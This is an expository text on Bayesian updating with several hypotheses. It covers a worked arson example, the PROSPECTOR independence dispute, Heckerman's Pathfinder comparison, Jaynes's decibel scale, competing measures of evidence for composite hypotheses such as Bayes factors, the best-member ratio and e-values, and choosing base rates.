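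Each clue alone still favours arson. A clue's average likelihood across the three suspects is (0.5 + 0.01 + 0.01) ÷ 3, or about 0.173, which is about 3.5 times its likelihood if the fire was an accident. But the product of the three likelihoods is now 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005 for each suspect and still 0.000125 for the accident. The factor for arson is therefore 0.4, which lowers its probability from 30% to 14.6%.

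If the clues arrive in the same order as before, the insurance raises the probability of arson to 59.8%. The owner then has 96% of the bundle's weight. The van is one-fifth as probable if the owner did it as if the wiring was at fault, so it lowers the probability of arson to 36.6%. The key card lowers it to 14.6%. An investigator who picked the best suspect for each clue would get a factor of 1,000, because that calculation leaves out the 0.01 probabilities. Averaging over the suspects separately for each clue, with fixed weights, would give a factor of about 42 and a 94.7% probability of arson.

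The change from 0.05 to 0.01 is a guess about how carefully an arsonist chooses the night. The verdict depends on this guess, because the three clues together favour arson only if this likelihood is above about 0.016. The smaller numbers matter as much as the 0.5s, because each suspect's product contains two of them and only one 0.5. In a real inquiry, though, people would spend most of their time discussing the 0.5s, which come from the suspicious facts themselves.

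### Clues that depend on one another

If the clues are not conditionally independent given a hypothesis, the investigator should use the likelihood of each clue given the hypothesis and all the clues already counted.

Suppose a camera at the gate photographed the worker at the minute the key card opened it. On its own, the photograph might also have likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.05. But once the investigators know about the card, a photograph of its owner is not very surprising on any hypothesis. They might give it a likelihood of 0.95 if the worker set the fire and 0.5 if the wiring was at fault, since the worker may have come back for some belongings. Together, the card and the photograph then favour the worker over the accident by a factor of 10 × 1.9 = 19, rather than 10 × 10 = 100.

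Another remedy is to merge the dependent clues into one. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 1988) describes how David Heckerman's team did this with Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases. Many of these diseases cause necrosis, or dead tissue, and the extent of the necrosis is closely related to its distribution. The team replaced the two features with one that had four values, such as "extensive and focal", and the pathologist advising them estimated the likelihood of each value for each disease.

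Ignoring dependence can make a conclusion too strong or too weak. *Statistical and metastatistical considerations in analysing the desirability of human Bayesian conservatism* (1981) argues that mathematics alone cannot settle which error is more common, but that real data usually depend on one another in ways that call for smaller revisions. Someone who treats such data, like the photograph and the key card, as independent will probably end up too confident.

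### The dispute over PROSPECTOR

The clues in the fire are independent given each suspect but not given arson. The insurance and the van each have an average likelihood of 0.2 given arson, so if they were independent given arson, they would occur together with a probability of 0.04. The true probability is 0.0175, because the clues point to different suspects and each makes the other's suspect less likely to be guilty. Researchers in artificial intelligence argued over the consequences of this in the 1980s.

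PROSPECTOR was an expert system for mineral exploration, a program that applied the knowledge of human specialists. Its designers, Duda, Hart and Nilsson, had it multiply the odds on a hypothesis by one Bayes factor for each clue. Each factor compared the hypothesis with its negation. This is valid if the clues are independent given the hypothesis and also given its negation.

In 1981, Pednault, Zucker and Muresan concluded that if a program makes both assumptions for every hypothesis on a list of more than two mutually exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses, no evidence can change the probability of any of them. If they were right, a program that strictly followed PROSPECTOR's method could learn nothing about those hypotheses from evidence.

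Glymour's *Independence Assumptions and Bayesian Updating* (1985) refuted this with a counterexample. It has three equally probable hypotheses and two clues. One clue has a probability of 1/2 under all three hypotheses, so it is irrelevant. The other is certain if H1 is true and impossible if H2 or H3 is true, so finding it proves H1. Both independence assumptions hold, yet the evidence changes the probabilities. Pednault and colleagues had relied on an earlier theorem whose derivation contained an algebraic error. Glymour pointed out that ruling out every hypothesis but one is a special case of Bayesian reasoning, so the program's assumptions at least allow learning by elimination. But the counterexample depends on a clue that eliminates hypotheses, and Glymour did not know whether the theorem would hold without such a clue.

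Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, showed that it would not. Johnson kept Glymour's irrelevant clue and gave the other one likelihoods of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 on the three hypotheses, so that it shifts their probabilities without eliminating any of them. Johnson also found an example in which both clues matter. It has four hypotheses, each with a prior of 1/4:

| | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 |
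|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the first clue | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Likelihood of the second clue | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The average likelihood of each clue is 1/2. The first clue changes only the probabilities of H1 and H2, and the second changes only those of H3 and H4. Johnson proved in general, and Jaynes later set as an exercise, that with more than two hypotheses, the two assumptions allow at most one clue to change the probability of each hypothesis. Pednault and colleagues were therefore wrong to say that evidence could have no effect, but right that the assumptions are far too strong.

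### The proof

Suppose there are n mutually exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses, and hypothesis Hᵢ has prior pᵢ. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the likelihoods of two clues given Hᵢ. Let A and B be the overall probabilities of finding each clue, which are the averages of aᵢ and bᵢ weighted by the priors. Let K be the covariance of the clues, which is the probability of finding both minus A × B. K is positive if the clues tend to occur together and negative if each makes the other less probable.

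Because the clues are independent given Hᵢ, the probability that Hᵢ is true and both clues occur is pᵢaᵢbᵢ. The probability that both occur and Hᵢ is false is what remains, AB + K − pᵢaᵢbᵢ. In the same way, the probability that the first clue occurs and Hᵢ is false is A − pᵢaᵢ, and for the second clue it is B − pᵢbᵢ. Dividing each of these by 1 − pᵢ gives the probabilities conditional on Hᵢ being false. Independence given the negation of Hᵢ then requires:

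(AB + K − pᵢaᵢbᵢ)(1 − pᵢ) = (A − pᵢaᵢ)(B − pᵢbᵢ)

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves:

K(1 − pᵢ) = pᵢ(aᵢ − A)(bᵢ − B)

This must hold for every hypothesis, so the two sides must also be equal when added up over all n of them. The left side adds up to K(n − 1), because the priors sum to 1. The right side adds up to the average of the products aᵢbᵢ minus AB, which is K itself. So K(n − 1) = K, or:

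K(n − 2) = 0

With two hypotheses this is true for any K, so the assumptions cause no trouble. With more than two, K must be zero. The earlier equation then becomes pᵢ(aᵢ − A)(bᵢ − B) = 0, so every hypothesis with a prior above zero has aᵢ = A or bᵢ = B. If a clue's likelihood on a hypothesis equals its overall average, the clue doesn't change the probability of that hypothesis, so at most one of the two clues can change it. With more clues, the same argument applies to every pair, so for each hypothesis, at most one clue on the list can change its probability.

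For the insurance and the van, K is about −0.002. With four hypotheses, the clues therefore cannot be independent given the negation of every hypothesis.

Johnson traced the trouble to carrying two assumptions over to a longer list of hypotheses, when Duda and colleagues had made them for one hypothesis and its negation. The assumptions were that the pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis and also independent given its negation. The first is often reasonable, at least as an approximation, but the second is much less so. Suppose two instruments with unrelated errors measure the same temperature. Given the true temperature, their readings are independent. Given only that the temperature is not 20 degrees, they are strongly dependent, because a reading of 31 on one instrument makes a reading near 31 on the other much more probable. According to Glymour, Judea Pearl and Jin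 Kim had already argued for keeping only the first assumption, which is the one the scoring procedure needs.

### Two ways of diagnosing disease

*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 1986) illustrates the same difficulty with three urns, one with equal numbers of white and black balls, one with only white balls, and one with only black balls. An urn is chosen at random, and balls are drawn from it with replacement. Drawing a black ball first leaves the probability of the mixed urn unchanged, because a black ball has probability 1/2 for that urn and also 1/2 on average over the other two. But if the first ball was white, a black ball on the second draw proves that the urn is the mixed one. This happens because "not the mixed urn" is a bundle of two hypotheses, and the white ball shifts all the weight within it to the all-white urn.

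Heckerman and Horvitz criticised expert systems that attach a fixed strength to each rule of the form "if this evidence, then that hypothesis". One was MYCIN, a medical program that called these strengths certainty factors. Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* concludes that certainty factors cannot handle a set of more than two mutually exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses.

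In his 1988 paper, Heckerman measured how much this matters in practice. Pathfinder covered 51 diseases and more than 100 features visible under a microscope. Heckerman ran it once with each disease scored on all the features and once with PROSPECTOR's method, which multiplies the odds of each disease against its negation. He rescaled the second method's probabilities because they did not add up to one. A junior pathologist recorded the features of 26 difficult biopsies, two of which were excluded because the expert found the descriptions confusing.

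In 17 of the remaining 24 cases, each method chose the diagnosis that the expert's own probabilities recommended. The expert also rated, from 0 to 10, how well each method's probabilities matched his beliefs. Full scoring averaged 8.52 and the odds method 7.33. Heckerman calls this difference significant, but at a level of 0.07, which is looser than the usual 0.05. The expert was also the pathologist who had supplied the program's likelihoods. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that full scoring gives better probabilities, and it doesn't show that full scoring led to better diagnoses.

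The odds method usually gave flatter distributions, in which the leading disease stood out less. Heckerman explains why with an invented case. Three hypotheses start out equally probable, and each clue has a likelihood of 0.8 on H1, 0.6 on H2 and 0.2 on H3. Every clue favours H1 over H2. But the average likelihood on "not H2" is (0.8 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.5, so the odds method counts each clue as evidence for H2. After ten clues it gives H1 a probability of 99.8% and H2 a probability of 75.6%, although only one of them can be true. Full scoring gives 94.7% and 5.3%. As more clues arrive, the odds method's probabilities for H1 and H2 both approach 100%, so rescaling brings them towards 50% each.

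The expert preferred the odds method in 5 of the 24 cases. Heckerman thinks that some dependent features remained in the program after the merging, so full scoring counted the same support twice and became too confident. The odds method double-counted too, but its flattening effect partly offset the error. An investigator cannot rely on errors offsetting each other in this way.

Heckerman also tested a method that his team had earlier modelled on the Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability for representing belief. The method combined the support that the features gave each disease, but a feature that could not occur with a disease left that disease's score unchanged. The expert gave the method an average rating of 0.03, and it chose the recommended diagnosis in only 12 of the 24 cases. Heckerman estimated that, by the expert's values, its extra errors were about as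 bad as an additional 1 in 100 risk of death. The method also counted the priors more than once, but he suspected that ignoring evidence against a disease was the bigger fault.

### Decibels and a hypothesis that comes back

Long calculations are easier in logarithms, because adding logarithms does the work of multiplying factors. Jaynes defines the evidence for a hypothesis as ten times the base-10 logarithm of its odds and measures it in decibels (db):

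evidence = 10 × log₁₀(odds)

Even odds are 0 db, odds of 2 to 1 are about 3 db, odds of 10 to 1 are 10 db, and odds of 100 to 1 are 20 db. Negative values mean odds against, so −10 db is 1 to 10. A clue with a Bayes factor of ten adds 10 db whether the hypothesis began at −60 or +20 db. Jaynes suggests 1 db is about the smallest change in plausibility that a person can notice.

He applies the scale to the boxes of widgets. Hypothesis A is a defect rate of one in three, B is one in six, and C is 99%. A starts at −10 db, B at +10 db, and C, with its prior of one in a million, at −60 db. The inspector then draws one defective widget after another.

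| Defective widgets in a row | A (1/3 defective) | B (1/6 defective) | C (99% defective) | Evidence for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0.0001% | −10 db |
| 3 | 44.4% | 55.5% | 0.01% | −1 db |
| 5 | 76.0% | 23.8% | 0.2% | +5 db |
| 7 | 90.9% | 7.1% | 2.0% | +10 db |
| 8 | 90.4% | 3.5% | 6.0% | +9.8 db |
| 10 | 62.6% | 0.6% | 36.8% | +2.2 db |
| 11 | 36.4% | 0.2% | 63.5% | −2.4 db |
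| 15 | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 99.3% | −21 db |

The likelihood of a defective widget on each hypothesis stays constant, yet defective widgets first raise the probability of A and then lower it. A defective widget is twice as probable on A as on B, so it adds 3 db to the evidence for A against B. It is almost three times as probable on C as on A, so it subtracts 4.7 db from the evidence for A against C. At the start B is far more probable than C, so "not A" is practically B, and each defective widget adds about 3 db to the evidence for A. C overtakes B between the seventh and eighth widgets. From then on "not A" is mostly C, and each further defective widget lowers the probability of A. The weights within the bundle "B or C" have changed, as the weights among the fire suspects did.

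The odds of C grow quickly with each defective widget. Such a widget is almost six times as probable on C as on B, so C gains nearly 8 db per defective widget while B leads, and 4.7 db once A leads. Ten defective widgets raise C by about 58 db, from one in a million to the point where an inspector has to take it seriously. *Multiple hypothesis testing*, a section of Jaynes's book *Probability Theory* (2003), calls C a "dead" hypothesis that very unexpected data can resurrect, and compares it to a fire extinguisher that nobody needs until there is a fire. A lower prior for C only delays its revival. If the prior were one in a billion, the inspector would need about six more defective widgets to reach the same point.

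Testing C against everything else with a single likelihood for "not C" raises the same problem as "arson" did. Online notes on *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* work out the numbers for the first two widgets. "Not C" means A or B, with B ten times as probable at first, so the likelihood of a defective widget under "not C" is 2/11, or about 18%. One defective widget doubles the odds of A against B, which raises the likelihood of another to 7/36, or about 19%, so the second is slightly weaker evidence for C than the first. As A becomes more probable relative to B, the likelihood approaches 1/3, and each further defective widget is weaker evidence for C.

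One good widget is 67 times as probable under A as under C, so it lowers the evidence for C relative to A by 18 db, about as much as four defective widgets raise it. C therefore gains on A in the long run only if more than about 79% of the widgets are defective. With the mixtures of good and defective widgets that A and B predict, C stays negligible.

Jaynes also advises demanding strong evidence before stopping a test, because further testing can always change the conclusion. If the inspector had planned to accept A as soon as the evidence for it reached +6 db, the test would have ended at the sixth defective widget, only a few widgets before the reversal. A would then have been at nearly 8 db, or about 86% probable. At 20 db, a hypothesis is more than 99% probable among those listed.

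How quickly an overlooked hypothesis can catch up with a rival depends on how much their predictions differ. Jaynes asks his readers to add a hypothesis F, that one widget in four is defective, and to suppose that the inspector finds defects at just that rate. According to the online notes, F then gains only about 1 db on A for every 14 widgets, so it needs about 280 widgets to gain 20 db.

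## Whether a bundle has a likelihood of its own

When the investigators averaged over the three suspects, they got a number for how well "arson" predicts the clues. Some statisticians regard that number as the likelihood of arson, while others see it as three likelihoods weighted by someone's opinions about the suspects. The choice affects how strongly evidence favours a bundle, and sometimes whether it favours the bundle at all.

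### Simple and composite hypotheses

A simple hypothesis fixes the probability of every possible observation. "This coin is fair" is simple because it gives one head a probability of 1/2 and two heads in a row 1/4. A composite hypothesis, such as a bundle, covers several simple ones and leaves open which is true.

Halpern and Pucella give this example in *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods*. Alice has two coins, one double-headed and one that lands heads three times in four. Bob has one fair coin. Alice gives Zoe one of her coins, and Bob gives Zoe his. Zoe chooses one of the two and tosses it, and it lands heads. Charlie knows all this except which coins Alice and Zoe chose. How strongly does the toss favour "it was Alice's coin" over "it was Bob's coin"?

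The likelihood of heads is 0.5 on Bob's coin, 1 on Alice's double-headed coin and 0.75 on her other coin. "Alice's coin" is a bundle of the last two hypotheses, and the set-up does not give it a likelihood of its own.

The same difficulty arises beyond coins. Halpern and Pucella describe a robot that must stop if a wall is within three units and otherwise drive on. Each exact distance gives a definite probability for each sensor reading, but "farther than three units" does not. "The owner did it" is also composite. The fire investigators were already averaging over careful and careless owners when they put the likelihood of the raised insurance at 0.5.

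### Averaging over the members

Bayesians define a bundle's likelihood as the weighted average of its members' likelihoods. If Alice is equally likely to hand over either coin, the likelihood of "Alice's coin" given heads is (1 + 0.75) ÷ 2 = 0.875. Dividing by 0.5 gives a Bayes factor of 1.75.

This answer follows from the rules of probability, and it is the only number that turns the prior odds on Alice's coin into the correct posterior odds. To use it, Charlie needs the weights. If he thinks Alice hands over the double-headed coin only one time in ten, the average is 0.775 and the factor is 1.55. Two observers with different weights can therefore report different strengths of evidence from the same toss. Weights are hardest to choose when someone knows almost nothing about the members. Dudbridge (2024) points out that standard "objective" rules for choosing them may give weights that nobody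 would find reasonable.

Charlie might try to avoid weights by giving each coin a share of the evidence and adding up Alice's shares. Halpern and Pucella work through this with an existing measure, the weight of evidence, which is a hypothesis's likelihood divided by the sum of the likelihoods of all the hypotheses. After heads, the double-headed coin gets 1 ÷ 2.25 = 4/9, Alice's other coin gets 1/3 and Bob's gets 2/9, so Alice's total is 7/9. If Alice had only the double-headed coin, her share would be 1 ÷ 1.5 = 2/3. By this measure, giving her a second coin that is less likely to land heads than the first makes heads stronger evidence for her.

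The addition is wrong because it treats the number of coins Alice has as evidence. It would give the right posterior if all three coins were equally probable at the start, but then "Alice's coin" would already have had a probability of 2/3 before the toss. If the prior probability of "Alice's coin" is 1%, treating 7/9 as its weight of evidence gives a posterior of 3.4%. The correct posterior is between 1.5% and 2.0%, however Charlie divides the 1% between Alice's two coins.

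### Declining to score the bundle

The philosopher Ian Hacking formulated the law of likelihood in 1965. Under this law, an observation supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable on the first, and the ratio of the two likelihoods measures how strongly. The statistician Richard Royall built a school of statistics on the law and proposed treating a ratio above 8 as fairly strong evidence and a ratio of 32 as strong.

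Royall applied the law only to simple hypotheses. On this view, heads supports the double-headed coin over Bob's by a factor of 2 and Alice's other coin over Bob's by a factor of 1.5, but there is no fact about how strongly it supports "Alice's coin". Royall wanted to separate three questions: how certain one is of a hypothesis, how strongly the data favour it over another, and what to do. A weighted average of the likelihoods uses an answer to the first question to answer the second.

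In *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm* (2015), Chalom and Prado say that Royall saw the restriction to simple hypotheses as an advantage, and that A. W. F. Edwards, another founder of the likelihood school, dismissed composite hypotheses as uninteresting to science. Chalom and Prado, who are ecologists, want to know whether data favour a stable animal population over a declining one. Many combinations of survival and birth rates produce a decline, so they cannot use the law of likelihood to compare the two hypotheses.

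Zhang (2009), in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*, criticizes Royall's approach to a medical example. A standard treatment succeeds in about 20% of patients, and a new one succeeded in 9 of 17. Doctors want to know whether the new treatment's success rate is above 20%. Royall advised comparing pairs of specific rates, one on each side of 20%. Zhang objects that the choice of pairs is subjective and that many comparisons may still leave the original question open.

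### Scoring the bundle by its best member

Zhang extends the law of likelihood to composite hypotheses by means of two axioms:

1. If even the worst-fitting member of one hypothesis has a higher likelihood than the best-fitting member of another, the evidence supports the first hypothesis over the second.
2. If the evidence supports a hypothesis over a rival, it also supports anything that the hypothesis entails over that rival.

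Suppose one of Alice's coins fits the evidence better than any of Bob's. By axiom 1, the evidence supports that coin over "Bob's coin". "It was that coin" entails "it was Alice's coin", so by axiom 2 the evidence also supports "Alice's coin" over "Bob's coin". The evidence therefore supports the bundle whose best member has the higher likelihood. Zhang measures the strength of this support by the ratio of the two best likelihoods, called the generalised likelihood ratio, although this measure doesn't follow from the axioms. For the toss it is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2.

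The rule needs no weights, so everyone who accepts the same list of members gets the same answer. For the new treatment, the best-fitting rate above 20% is 9/17, the best-fitting rate at or below 20% is 20%, and the ratio of their likelihoods is 91. Averaging can give a larger ratio. If every rate within each hypothesis has equal weight, the Bayes factor is about 270, because the average for "20% or less" includes rates near zero, at which nine successes would be almost impossible.

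Bayesians disagree with Zhang about axiom 2. The axiom resembles Hempel's special consequence condition, and the security footage at the factory is a counterexample to both. By axiom 2 the footage supports arson over an accident, with a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, yet it lowered the probability of arson. Anyone who takes "supports" to mean "raises the probability of" has to reject the axiom.

David Bickel defends the best-member rule on different grounds. Bickel (2012), in *The Strength of Statistical Evidence for Composite Hypotheses*, presents it as a formal version of inference to the best explanation, in which people judge a position by its best account of the evidence. Bickel (2014), in *Model fusion and multiple testing in the likelihood paradigm*, proves that the best-member ratio is the only measure of evidence that is coherent and also equals the change in the odds for some choice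 of prior. A measure is coherent if it never gives a hypothesis more support than it gives something the hypothesis entails. Posterior probability is coherent but does not measure the change in the odds. A Bayes factor does measure it, but can be incoherent.

The qualification "some choice of prior" matters a good deal, because the prior that makes the theorem work puts all of each hypothesis's weight on whichever member turns out to fit best. Charlie could not write that prior down until after the toss. Bickel acknowledges that the ratio can differ markedly from the change in the odds for someone with an ordinary prior, and lists this among the reasons the rule remains controversial.

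The best-member ratio can be much larger than the Bayes factor when the best-fitting member is implausible. Suppose Alice would hand over her double-headed coin only one time in a million, and Zoe's coin lands heads ten times in a row. The best-member ratio for "Alice's coin" is 1,024, which comes entirely from the double-headed coin, though Alice almost certainly kept it. The Bayes factor is about 58, nearly all of it from her other coin. A defender of the best-member rule can reply that a coin's plausibility is a matter for the prior, not the evidence, but Charlie's prior for "Alice's coin" is a single number, and multiplying its odds by 1,024 gives the wrong posterior. To get the right one, Charlie has to split the bundle and give each coin its own prior, as a Bayesian would.

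The exaggeration is limited, because the average cannot be lower than the best member's likelihood times that member's weight. The best likelihood is therefore at most the average divided by that weight. With two equally weighted coins, it is at most twice the average, however many tosses Charlie sees. If the best member's weight is one in a million, its likelihood can be a million times the average. A member that somebody invents after seeing the evidence, to fit it perfectly, will always have the best likelihood.

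### Several tosses

Suppose Zoe now tosses the same coin more than once. The table gives each coin's likelihood for the whole sequence, then the factor for "Alice's coin" over Bob's under three scoring methods.

| Result | Double-headed | 3/4 heads | Bob's coin | Average, equal weights | Best coin for the whole sequence | New best coin for each toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 2 |
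| Heads, heads | 1 | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 3.125 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads, tails | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Heads, heads, tails | 0 | 0.1406 | 0.125 | 0.56 | 1.125 | 2 |

The last column contains the mistake that gave a factor of 1,000 for arson. It uses the double-headed coin to explain the heads and the 3/4 coin to explain the tails, although Zoe tossed a single coin. Under Zhang's and Bickel's rule, we calculate the likelihood of all the evidence on each member of the bundle and only then pick the highest. After heads and tails, Alice's likelihood therefore comes from the 3/4 coin alone, and the evidence weakly favors Bob. Picking the best member separately for each toss makes the evidence neutral instead.

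Even so, the rule makes it easy to make the mistake by accident. Suppose that one laboratory sees the heads and reports a best-member ratio of 2, and another sees the tails and reports 0.5. Anyone who multiplies the published ratios gets 1, but the correct ratio for the combined data is 0.75. A reader cannot combine the evidence from the ratios alone, but could do so if both laboratories published the likelihood of their data on each coin, by multiplying the two likelihoods for each coin and taking the largest product. Chalom and Prado's conclusion that a researcher who accepts the generalised ratio cannot combine evidence from several sources is therefore too strong.

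Bayes factors from separate studies multiply only if the second laboratory starts from the weights the first one ended with, as the fire investigators did from clue to clue. If it started again from equal weights, it would report 0.25 for the tails, and the product would be about 0.44 instead of the 0.375 in the table.

In the bottom row, the methods differ on whether the evidence favours Alice or Bob. Two heads and a tail rule out the double-headed coin and fit the 3/4 coin slightly better than Bob's. The best-member rule favours Alice by a factor of 1.125. The average favours Bob, because half of the "Alice's coin" bundle has been refuted. The average would favour Alice only if her 3/4 coin had held more than 8/9 of the weight beforehand.

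Heads followed by tails also produces the incoherence that Bickel objects to. If Bob's coin has a prior of one half and each of Alice's coins a quarter, the two tosses raise the probability of the 3/4 coin from 25% to 27% and lower the probability that the coin is Alice's from 50% to the same 27%. To a Bayesian this is no more puzzling than the footage's effect on the probabilities for the owner and for arson.

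### Keeping the members separate

Halpern and Pucella say that Charlie doesn't know which likelihood is right for "Alice's coin", so he should carry that uncertainty through the calculation and get a set of answers, rather than average the likelihoods or pick one. After one head, the weight of evidence for Alice's coin is 2/3 if it is the double-headed one and 3/5 if it is the other. If Charlie gives Alice and Bob equal priors, the posterior for Alice's coin is either 67% or 60%.

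This approach needs a prior for "Alice's coin" as a whole but no weights within it. Halpern and Pucella prove that the ends of the range are the lowest and highest posteriors a Bayesian could get from any division of Alice's prior between her coins. An implausible member can widen the range but cannot determine the answer on its own. However, the range may be too wide to use. After two heads and a tail, Charlie can say only that the probability of Alice's coin is between 0% and 53%.

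When there are several observations, Halpern and Pucella ask whether the same member of the bundle is responsible for all of them. If Zoe tosses one coin twice and gets two heads, the factor for Alice is 4 or 2.25. If Zoe gets a coin from Alice before each toss, and the second may differ from the first, the factor can also be 3. Halpern and Pucella think that the same member is responsible in most real cases, as it is in the factory fire.

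Keeping the members separate also helps when the uncertainty on the two sides is connected. Suppose Bob has a second coin, which lands heads only one time in three. If Alice and Bob choose independently, the factor for Alice after one head can range from 1.5 to 3. But if they agreed that either she gives her double-headed coin and he gives his fair one, or both give their other coins, the factor can only be 2 or 2.25. The robot could face a similar case if its sensor came from one of two factories, one of which made more reliable sensors. Because the same sensor takes every reading, the correct likelihoods for "near" and "far" come from the same factory. A Bayesian can also handle such a case, by assigning a probability to the agreement or the factory.

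### E-values

Since about 2020, statisticians have worked intensively on another measure, the e-value. Vovk and Wang (2020), in *E-values*, describe it as the payoff of a bet against a hypothesis. The bettor stakes one dollar, and if the hypothesis is true, the average payoff is at most one dollar. A large payoff is a reason to doubt the hypothesis, since a payoff above 20 dollars has at most a 1 in 20 chance if the hypothesis is true. The average of any e-values against the same hypothesis is also an e-value, and so is their product if they are independent.

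A bet against Bob's coin that pays the Bayes factor with equal weights gives 1.75 on heads and 0.25 on tails. If the coin is Bob's, the average payoff is (1.75 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 1, so the bet is fair and the Bayes factor is an e-value. A bet that pays the best-member ratio gives 2 on heads and 0.5 on tails, because after a tail Alice's best coin is the other one. Its average payoff is 1.25, so the ratio is not an e-value. Choosing the member after seeing the result exaggerates the evidence against a true hypothesis, even with one toss.

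A bet against a bundle must have an average payoff of at most 1 under every member, since any of them might be true. The Bayes factor against "Alice's coin" pays 0.57 on heads and 4 on tails. Its average payoff is 1 over the two coins together, but 1.43 if the coin is Alice's 3/4 coin, so it is not an e-value. A bet that pays 2/3 on heads and 2 on tails is an e-value, because its average payoff is 1 on the 3/4 coin and 2/3 on the double-headed one. These payoffs are the likelihood ratios of Bob's coin to the 3/4 coin, which is the harder of Alice's coins to tell from Bob's.

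*E-values as statistical evidence* describes the general case as many games played at once, one against each member of the bundle, all with the same data. The bundle's e-value can be no larger than the smallest winnings from these games. The evidence against a bundle is therefore only as strong as the weakest evidence against any of its members.

The paper compares e-values with likelihood ratios, Bayes factors and p-values on 21 criteria proposed by different schools. Only the plain likelihood ratio cannot handle composite hypotheses at all. Bayes factors handle them by using a prior, and accumulate properly across studies if the analyst fixes the prior in advance. The generalised likelihood ratio also handles them and is coherent, but it doesn't accumulate properly across studies and does not by itself limit how often the evidence is misleading. Among the measures that can handle composite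 hypotheses, e-values satisfy the most criteria, though the paper warns that the criteria aren't all equally important.

E-values still require a choice, because there are many fair bets against the same hypothesis, and analysts who choose different ones will report different evidence. An e-value measures evidence against one hypothesis, but a small e-value need not be evidence for it, because the analyst may have bet so cautiously that no data could produce a large payoff.

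### Where the approaches agree

All sides accept Zhang's first axiom, that the evidence favours a bundle if every member predicts it better than every rival does. Any weighted average of the members' likelihoods is then higher than any weighted average of the rivals', and the best member's likelihood is higher than the best rival's. Every value in Halpern and Pucella's range also favours the bundle. Royall would not score a composite hypothesis in general, but he accepted that the evidence favours the bundle in such cases. He observed that only in these cases do the odds shift the same way whatever prior one holds.

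Alice's coins meet the condition after one head, because even the one less likely to land heads does so with probability 0.75, compared with Bob's 0.5. The exact factor is still disputed, but it lies between 1.5 and 2, which is weak by Royall's benchmarks. Arson met the condition on the insurance, the van and the key card taken together, so the factor of 10 would have been the same whatever the suspects' weights. Arson did not meet it on the security footage, so the weights mattered there.

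## Base rates for each hypothesis and for the ones not listed

The weights within a bundle come from its members' priors, so an investigator needs a prior for every member as well as one for the bundle. The fire investigators gave arson 30% and split it equally among three suspects. If they thought the owner had the most to gain, they could have given the owner 20% and the other two 8% and 2%, but the shares would still have to add up to 30%.

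### Dividing a prior among the members

Suppose the investigators realise that the competitor could have set the fire in person or hired someone to do it. Their list now has five hypotheses, but they have learned nothing new about the fire. They should split the competitor's 10% prior, perhaps into 6% and 4%, and leave the other priors unchanged. The raised insurance cover has a likelihood of 0.05 under both versions, so the products are 0.003 and 0.002, which add up to the competitor's old product of 0.005. The posterior probability is still 52.6% for the owner and 63.2% for arson.

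The two versions may predict other clues differently. The probability of bringing the van might be 0.7 for a competitor acting in person and 0.2 for a hired arsonist. With weights of 60% and 40%, these average 0.5, which is the likelihood the investigators had already given the van if the competitor was guilty. If the average had been different, they would have needed to correct the old estimate or one of the new ones.

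People who have no statistics often give every hypothesis on the list the same prior, because that seems neutral. With one accident and three arsonists, each hypothesis gets 25%, so arson starts at 75%. With nine arsonists it starts at 90%, and with n arsonists at n ÷ (n + 1). Someone who listed nine kinds of electrical fault and three arsonists would start arson at 25%. The prior for arson therefore depends on how finely someone happened to divide each side. Experiments have found a similar effect in intuitive judgements: people rate an event as more probable when the experimenter lists more of the ways it could happen.

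Adding suspects can change the conclusion substantially. The insurance, the van and the key card together raised the probability of arson from 30% to 81%. If six more suspects join the list and all nine share the 30% equally, the same clues raise it only to 63%, because the six new hypotheses predict the clues no better than an accident does. If the investigators instead give equal priors to all ten hypotheses (the nine suspects and an accident), the probability of arson ends up at 97%.

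The remedy is to set the prior for arson first, then divide it among the suspects. The investigators could give the whole 30% to three people only because they had ruled out everybody else. In most inquiries the bundle needs one more hypothesis, "arson by somebody we don't suspect yet", with its own share of the arson prior. When a new suspect turns up, that person's prior comes out of this share, and the prior for an accident stays at 70%.

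### Estimating a base rate

Investigators usually take their priors from base rates. A base rate is the frequency of an event in a group of comparable cases, which statisticians call the reference class. *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (Dethier 2025) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test that is wrong for 5% of people who have the disease and 5% of those who don't. A randomly chosen person who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of being ill, because false positives far outnumber true ones. People often answer 95%, which is the likelihood, or the probability that someone who is ill tests positive.

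Dethier notes that even statisticians who usually avoid priors accept one in this case, because everybody can agree on how common the disease is. Few hypotheses have such frequency data. Titelbaum (2022), in *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism*, quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober, who wants priors to rest on frequency data or on a well-supported theory such as Mendel's laws of inheritance. Titelbaum replies that priors without such support need not be arbitrary, since they may reflect a discipline's accepted practices or a considered preference for simple theories.

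Suppose the investigators of the factory fire have records of 1,000 earlier fires. The factory belongs to a failing firm and has old wiring, so it falls into several reference classes.

| Reference class | Arson | Accident | Share of arson |
|---|---|---|---|
| All factory fires | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Fires at failing firms | 60 | 70 | 46% |
| Fires in buildings with old wiring | 60 | 350 | 15% |

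Each of these shares is the right prior for someone who knows only the corresponding fact about the building. The best class would be fires at failing firms with old wiring, but if the records contain only five such fires, the share among them is mostly due to chance.

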